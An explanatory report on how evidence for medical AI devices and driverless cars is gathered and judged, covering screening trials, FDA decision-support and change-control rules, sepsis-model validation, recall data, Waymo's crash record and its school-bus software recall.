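Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study can't establish it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This suggests that either the AI didn't help or something else had changed. The doctors were also experienced, so the study can't show what happens to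 trainees who never learn to work without AI.

### Breast screening with AI in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* describes how, in the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist read every image, whereas ChestLink signs off some normal chest X-rays by itself.

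Early results showed that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and that radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support (338, compared with 262 without it), according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But extra detections do not prove that screening has improved, because some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient.

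For that reason, the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancer, which is cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The rate would rise if radiologists trusted low scores too much and missed cancers they should have found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

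| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 338/420.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That is too strong, because a difference of 11 women between groups of about 53,000 could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial set out to show that AI support was not worse by more than 20%, and it succeeded.

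The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the extra detections alone would have raised it to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, so finding them sooner may mean earlier treatment. Some might never have caused symptoms.

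Supervision probably worked in MASAI because the software directed radiologists' attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Two radiologists read each of those, and radiologists still decided which women to call back. They evidently didn't accept every warning, since specificity stayed the same. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the software proposed the answer that a single radiologist had to give, and nobody else checked it.

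This explanation is an inference, because MASAI tested the whole workflow and didn't compare triage with and without the marks on the images. One weakness of the workflow is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who may be less alert because of that score and miss it. The interval cancer results suggest that such misses did not become much more common overall, at least with this software in the Swedish programme. The trial also couldn't show how ten years of AI support might affect radiologists' own skill.

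### Software that US law leaves to the clinician

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need FDA clearance. The law relies on clinicians to catch bad advice, provided that they can check where it comes from. According to FDA, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic or monitoring instrument.
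2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

For example, a program might read a patient's record and list treatments for kidney failure, with the relevant guideline and an explanation of how the patient fits it. Software for patients doesn't qualify. Neither does the AI in MASAI, because it analyses images.

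In January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation of the third criterion. Its 2022 guidance had excluded software that gave a specific output (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022), because the agency reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list of options. The law firm Sidley (2022) objected that all decision support involves automation, and that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one diagnosis is by far the most probable.

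The FDA partly accepts that objection in its new guidance. A program that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. For instance, a program could now recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms and previous treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment.

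The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours may not be. The 6 January edition still mentioned the limit under the third criterion in at least one place, which the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. A replacement dated 29 January removed the limit from that criterion's list of requirements.

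The evidence supports the limit on urgent decisions, but it gives much less support to the idea that clinicians will catch errors if they can review the basis of the advice. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could review the mammogram itself, which is about as complete a basis as anyone could offer, and many still accepted the wrong grade. The comparison is indirect, because the exemption doesn't cover image analysis and a written guideline may be easier to check than a faint shadow. The experiment also didn't compare single answers with lists, so it can't settle the argument over single answers.

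The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians actually do it. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases. A stronger condition would require developers to give clinicians some deliberately wrong recommendations before release and count how many they reject. This would be excessive for a program that reminds doctors about vaccinations, but for one that names a single diagnosis, it would test the safeguard that the exemption depends on.

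## Evidence: what test results and fleet records can support

A hospital considering a diagnostic classifier, or a city considering a driving system, usually has to judge it by results from elsewhere. Those results can mislead if the local patients or roads differ from those in the test, or if the test was too small to reveal rare failures.

### Distribution shift and shortcuts

In a distribution shift, a model's development data and the data it meets in use have different joint distributions P(x, y), where x is the input, such as an X-ray, and y is the true answer. Several things can cause this:

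- The inputs look different, for example because a hospital has bought a new camera.
- The condition becomes more or less common, for example because a clinic starts screening people without symptoms.
- The link between input and answer changes. If doctors start ordering a blood test for every patient instead of only those they suspect of infection, an order for that test becomes much weaker evidence of illness.

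A shift does most damage when the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks on photographs of skin lesions and chest drains on X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain. But the patients who need the classifier haven't been treated yet, so they have no drain to detect.

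Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set have already been treated with a drain, and the classifier finds all of those but only half of the others. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity for untreated patients is 50%. In experiments on two large public collections of chest X-rays, performance fell when researchers left out the images with drains.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee described a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. A model could then tell the groups apart by any difference between the collections, including the patient's position and the letters that mark left and right on the film. The researchers found that classifiers with excellent scores relied on such features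 and did much worse on images from other hospitals.

If a model relies on a shortcut, testing it on images held out from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because those images contain the same shortcut. External validation, which means testing at a hospital that supplied no training data, is more likely to expose it. External validation can also fail if the shortcut is present at every hospital, as chest drains are, so researchers also need to test on images without it.

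### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, released software that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the score threshold they examined, the software raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

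Their overall measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model got 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the figure ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, so the model was no better than guessing in some places but good in others.

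The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which was probably one of its weaknesses. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert could come after the decision it was supposed to prompt.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the software caught 60% of sepsis cases.

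| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites. But no single threshold would have suited them all, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

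The software did worst at the two university centres that take the most complicated patients. Most sepsis cases there began after the patient had left the emergency department, and sepsis that develops in hospital is harder to predict.

The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic doesn't consider the scores reliable at that point. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the software gave a usable warning for only about 42% of the total.

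The study may also overstate the software's accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, which could make its own prediction count as correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed the same when the new version arrived and staff at all four systems had already been receiving alerts from the old one. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

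The results also depend on whether predictions are counted by patient or by individual score. The software rescores each patient every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13% of the patients it flagged at some point went on to develop sepsis, but only about one in 69 of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis onset. The 13% is useful to a team drawing up a daily watch list, but for a nurse who has to respond to every alert, the relevant rate is closer to one in 69.

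### What a positive result means

Wong and colleagues measured the highest specificity at MetroHealth. The software raised false alarms for a much larger share of patients without sepsis in Oregon, but flagged patients there were still more likely to have sepsis than those at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

The same effect made positive reports from the eye-screening devices less reliable where retinopathy was rarer. With p for the prevalence, the chance that a positive result is right, called the positive predictive value or PPV, is

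PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The table shows this for 1,000 people tested with a classifier that has 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, close to the results of the IDx-DR trial.

| Prevalence | People with the disease | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 174 | 80 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | about 17 | 98 | 15% |

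The same calculation is easier to do with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.87/0.10, or 8.7. At 20% prevalence, the odds go from 1:4 to 8.7:4. At 2%, they go from 1:49 to 8.7:49, so the patient probably still does not have the disease.

Negative results become more reliable as the disease becomes rarer, but that is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate. At 2% prevalence, 99.7% of its negative results would be correct, but so would 98% of the results from a program that called everyone healthy.

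A hospital that puts its own prevalence into the formula may still be too optimistic, because sensitivity can also change. Where a disease is rare, clinics often see it at an earlier stage, when there is less to detect. *Transforming sepsis management* adds that the definition of a case strongly affects measured performance. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could measure different sensitivities for the same software on the same patients.

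### Clinical evidence and recalls

A hospital needs trustworthy figures from the device's maker to do these calculations, but the maker may have none. The usual 510(k) route to the US market doesn't require a prospective test on people, so a device can go on sale without a study like the MASAI breast-screening trial.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

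Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that had it, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. If 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, about 8% of those without it would be.

This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues took each device's validation status from public FDA summaries, and a maker may have run tests that the summary leaves out. Makers careful enough to run trials may also write better software. Recall counts are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that monitors its products closely will find more faults to correct. This could help explain why devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, though Lee and colleagues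 suggest that investor pressure to launch early may be responsible.

Many of the faults that led to recalls were discovered within months of clearance, so longer testing might have found some of them before patients were exposed. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

US authorities are still working out how to check performance after sale. The FDA asked for public comment on methods in September 2025, and Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

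### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the most important outcome for a driving system and the hardest to measure, because they are rare per mile. Human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

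e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, popularized this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

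A modest improvement takes far longer to prove. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 100 deaths in 10 billion miles, and a system that was 20% safer would cause about 80. Chance can move a count of 80 by about 18 in either direction, so 10 billion miles would barely be enough to show that the system was safer.

The rule works only if the rate stays constant. A company can learn little about driving in a city centre from miles on an empty desert road, and miles driven with last year's software may not apply to this year's.

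The same rule applies to patients. If a classifier finds all 60 cancers in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

### Simulation and scenario tests

Developers cannot accumulate 300 million driverless miles before their first driverless trip, so they use tests that present rare situations often. In a scenario test, engineers specify a situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary the speeds, distances and light. They can run a few versions on a track with a dummy and thousands more in simulation.

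To turn the results into a crash rate, the engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs. If situation i arises fᵢ times per mile and the car crashes in a fraction pᵢ of the runs, then

crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

If a child steps in front of the car once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the test dummy in one of every 1,000 runs, this situation adds one collision per 100 million miles to the estimated rate. A fleet might need years to measure a rate that low on the road, but engineers can run 100,000 simulations overnight. However, if children actually step out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the real rate for this situation is ten times higher. The estimated total also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is.

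Simulators can find some of those missing situations by generating ordinary traffic until something goes wrong. *TeraSim* (2025) used one such simulator to test the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, over about 6,000 episodes. The planner crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers. The planner had perfect information about its surroundings, so this figure excludes crashes caused by poor recognition. It could still be too high if the simulated road users behave more dangerously than real ones.

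A simulator is credible to the extent that its developers have checked it against reality. A simulated car should need the same distance to stop on a wet road as the real one, and simulated sensors should miss what real sensors miss. Simulated drivers should cut in about as often as drivers do in recorded traffic. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, for instance, tests with a real car and a dummy supported Volvo's simulations of what its automatic brakes would have done.

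Before a new release, a developer could use simulation to predict how often its cars will brake hard, then compare the prediction with the actual rate over the next million miles on the road. Hard braking is common enough to test the prediction quickly, although a simulator that predicts it well might still be wrong about fatal crashes. The developer should also withhold some test scenarios from the engineers who improve the software. If they tune it until it passes every test, the pass rate no longer shows how it will handle a new situation.

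### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its crashes and those of human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because US regulators estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver hit a Waymo.

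The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human benchmark were exact, which makes them somewhat too narrow.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
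| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo uses the methods of its peer-reviewed papers. The most recent paper, a 2025 comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The preprint covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts during that period, so the researchers read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash.

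By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers on similar roads. That is 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

### How fair the comparison is

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark is 1.27, which is an average over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, and includes no estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's benchmark and about 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues'.

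The two comparisons also cover different periods and count injuries differently, so the gap isn't due to the benchmark alone. Waymo has good reason to compare its cars with drivers on the same dense streets, where crashes are more frequent, but its percentage depends heavily on how it adjusts for those streets. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers in both comparisons.

Another complaint is that the average human driver is too low a benchmark, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suggest that the comparison mainly shows the value of that braking technology.

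Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims from more than 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars don't explain much of the difference. No one has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because there is no record of how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating human drivers on average does not by itself make a system "safe".

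The results also cover a limited set of roads. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark comes from the same areas, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the results may not hold on other roads. The figures don't apply to driving in snow, and they leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

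Waymo's employees wrote the main papers, but this is less reason to doubt the results than it may seem, because US law requires the crash reports and Waymo publishes the data that other researchers need to repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own method, though they still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions they read, from Waymo and other companies, had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out completely.

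*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If a company's cars avoid intersection crashes especially well, those crashes should make up a smaller share of its total than they do for human drivers. The pattern for intersection and single-vehicle crashes agreed with the earlier mileage-based results, but this method can't show whether the total number of crashes fell.

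Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo. But crashes can also injure people outside the Waymo, and an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the seat. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone, so empty cars can't account for most of the improvement.

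The evidence on deaths is much weaker. By the rule of three, even no deaths over 271.3 million miles would have shown only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the national average for human drivers. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show that the software avoids mistakes that people made, but they can't show how often it would cause a fatal crash that a person would have avoided.

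Waymo's software also changed many times while its cars drove these miles. The company says recent miles dominate because its fleet has grown so much, and its cars did drive about 100 million of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. But the record is still far too coarse to judge a single release. At about 17 million miles a month, an update that doubled Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes would cause roughly one extra every five months. The company would probably replace the software before anyone could detect the change from those crashes alone.

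### Repeated failures behind a good average

Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae. An overall average can also hide large differences between types of crash. By Waymo's own breakdown, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. The 88 front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of its injury crashes. The Waymo may have been the car in front in many of them, since Teoh and colleagues found that its cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead.

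Some failures don't appear in injury statistics. The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall led to citations but no collisions, so it didn't change the injury rate, even though a child could have been crossing any time the fault occurred.

Cars that share a planner can all make the same mistake, and a diagnostic classifier can make the same mistake about a patient more than once. Suppose a device misses 13% of patients with a disease. If its misses were independent, two annual screenings would both miss only 0.13², or 1.7%, of these patients. But if the device misses a form of the disease because it looks unlike the training images, it may miss the same patients again the next year. In the worst case, the second screening finds none of them, and 13% of patients with the disease receive two negative results.

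Breaking the results down by situation can expose such problems, but it leaves fewer events in each category. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. That estimate was based on three crashes and had an interval of 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been much lower than the human rate or more than three times as high. After more miles, Waymo reported nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 it would have expected from human drivers.

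If developers can test a known danger directly, they don't have to wait for enough crashes. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus 1,000 times in varied, realistic tests and never passes it illegally. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 0.3% per encounter. But a fleet that meets 500 stopped school buses a day could still make more than one illegal pass daily if its failure rate were close to that limit, so the developer would need many more tests.

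## Updates: keeping an approval valid as the software changes

Test results apply to the software version that was tested. Waymo's cars reached 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The release that made them drive past stopped school buses came out the following month, so the fault could not have appeared in those miles.

Makers keep patching and retraining their software to fix known faults and because an unchanged model can lose accuracy as cameras, patients and roads change. Each update can also introduce new faults, so regulators have to decide which changes need new evidence.

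### Locked and learning systems

AI devices on the US market are "locked", which Healthcare Dive defines as having an algorithm that can't adapt or change over time. A locked classifier always gives the same output for the same image, so a trial of it stays relevant as long as the patients and equipment stay similar.

Many products are a series of locked versions. Waymo releases new driving software on a regular schedule and sends urgent repairs in between. Engineers can tell which version was driving in any incident, but evidence from older versions counts for less after each release.

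A continuously learning system would adjust itself during use, perhaps after every confirmed diagnosis, so no version would last long enough for a proper trial. The system might also learn its own mistakes, because a doctor who accepts a wrong report and enters it as the diagnosis gives the software a false answer to learn from. If 100 hospitals each ran a copy that learned from local patients, they would soon be using 100 different products with the same name.

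### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

The FDA generally requires a US maker to submit another application before making a significant change to a device already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is slow if the maker retrains its model every few months. Since 2022, US law has therefore allowed an optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker lists future changes in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

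The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It recommends three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results it has to achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

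In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a January webinar, the agency's staff explained these parts in more detail. The webinar covered the previous edition of the guidance, which had the same structure. The staff advised makers to list only a few specific, testable changes. The protocol should cover data handling, retraining, performance tests and release, and a table should link each change to its tests. The staff didn't rule out automatic updates, but suggested that makers set clear limits on them.

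A plan can cover better accuracy from retraining, new sources of the same kind of input, or use in a subgroup of the original patients for whom the maker now has more data. It can't change the intended use. In the webinar's example, the plan for software that highlights possible cancers during imaging allowed retraining for speed, as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. The maker could release a version that was 20% faster and equally accurate. But using the software with a different dose of the imaging drug required a new application, because the plan didn't mention doses.

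### A worked example: adding a camera

Suppose a company sells an eye-screening device that works with one camera and expects to add a second. The FDA generally wants planned changes to stay within the device's indications for use, but it may accept an additional compatible device, such as a camera, and it encourages makers to discuss such additions with it before they apply.

In the description of modifications, the company states that it will retrain the algorithm on photographs from both cameras and release it to all clinics at once. Under the protocol, the company photographs new patients with both cameras and has experts grade their eyes. The update passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 80% on each camera and specificity meets a similar condition. In the impact assessment, the company identifies the risk that learning from camera B makes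 the software worse on camera A, which is why the protocol requires testing on both.

If the true sensitivity is s and n patients in the test have the disease, the lower end of the interval will be at about

s − 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

If the software's sensitivity is 87% and the study includes 50 patients with the disease, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 78%, so the update fails even though the software is good enough. With 100 patients, the lower end is about 80.4%, which just passes. If 12.3% of the people tested have the disease, the company needs about 810 participants to find 100 patients. The company therefore still has to run a sizeable study, although the plan saves it an application.

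| What the company wants to release | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera B, after passing every test | No | The plan lists it and the company followed the protocol |
| Camera B, after measuring 84% sensitivity in 100 patients | Probably | The plan lists it, but the lower end of the interval is about 77% |
| Camera C | Probably | The plan doesn't list it |
| Camera B, for children | Yes | The device was for adults, so the intended use has changed |

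In the "probably" cases, the company has to follow the FDA's ordinary rules on device changes. Those rules will usually require an application, because a plan should contain only changes that would otherwise have needed an application.

If each version may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity can fall 10 points over five updates even though every update passes. To avoid this, the FDA asks makers to compare each modified version with the original. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. For subgroups of patients, the protocol required it to be no worse than the previous version, so repeated updates under that rule could still reduce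 accuracy for a subgroup.

### Why few makers use the plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that public documents included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a description of how the maker would notify users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA may have seen parts of the plans that weren't made public.

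Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain it. They conclude that unidentified barriers remain.

Timing is probably part of the explanation, since the FDA didn't publish its first final guidance until December 2024, when many of these devices were already on sale or under review. Another likely reason is that a maker has to know what it will want to change when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate this. Predicting changes is even harder if the product runs on a model that another company controls. A maker that expects only one significant change in the next few years may also find it simpler to file another application then.

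The EU is moving in the same direction. Under its AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the maker defined it in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. The proposed reform would also add change control plans to the EU's medical device law.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

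Waymo doesn't need federal permission to change its driving software, so it could repair the school-bus fault quickly. A year later, there is still dispute over whether the repair worked.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents.

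Waymo's engineers traced the problem to the August release, in which the car sometimes prioritized keeping out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release to fix it, according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA. Waymo installed the repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars that autumn. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the district's lawyer, who complained that five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. Some of the cars in those five incidents may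 still have had the old software, since the installation took another 12 days.

The district asked Waymo not to operate when students travel to and from school. On 24 November NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply, in an email published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo refused. It announced a recall on 5 December and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles that all already had the repair, so it did not change how they drove. When its cars drove into floodwater the following spring, Waymo restricted its service before working on the software.

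The incidents continued after the recall, and by late January 2026 the district had counted 23 in total, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB opened its own inquiry on 23 January. One of the incidents it is investigating happened in Austin on 12 January, when a Waymo passed a stopped bus after a remote worker gave a wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the NTSB, so human drivers also break this law often.

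On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. It has not concluded that the repair failed, and it keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

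### Did the repair work?

Most of the illegal passes came after the repair, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the period after the repair was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. Suppose the cars made 20 illegal passes in that time and the repair then cut the weekly rate by 70%. Over the next 36 school weeks they would make about 24 more, which is a majority of the total. The relevant measure is the number of illegal passes per stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so the agency may be able to calculate this rate, but the public can't.

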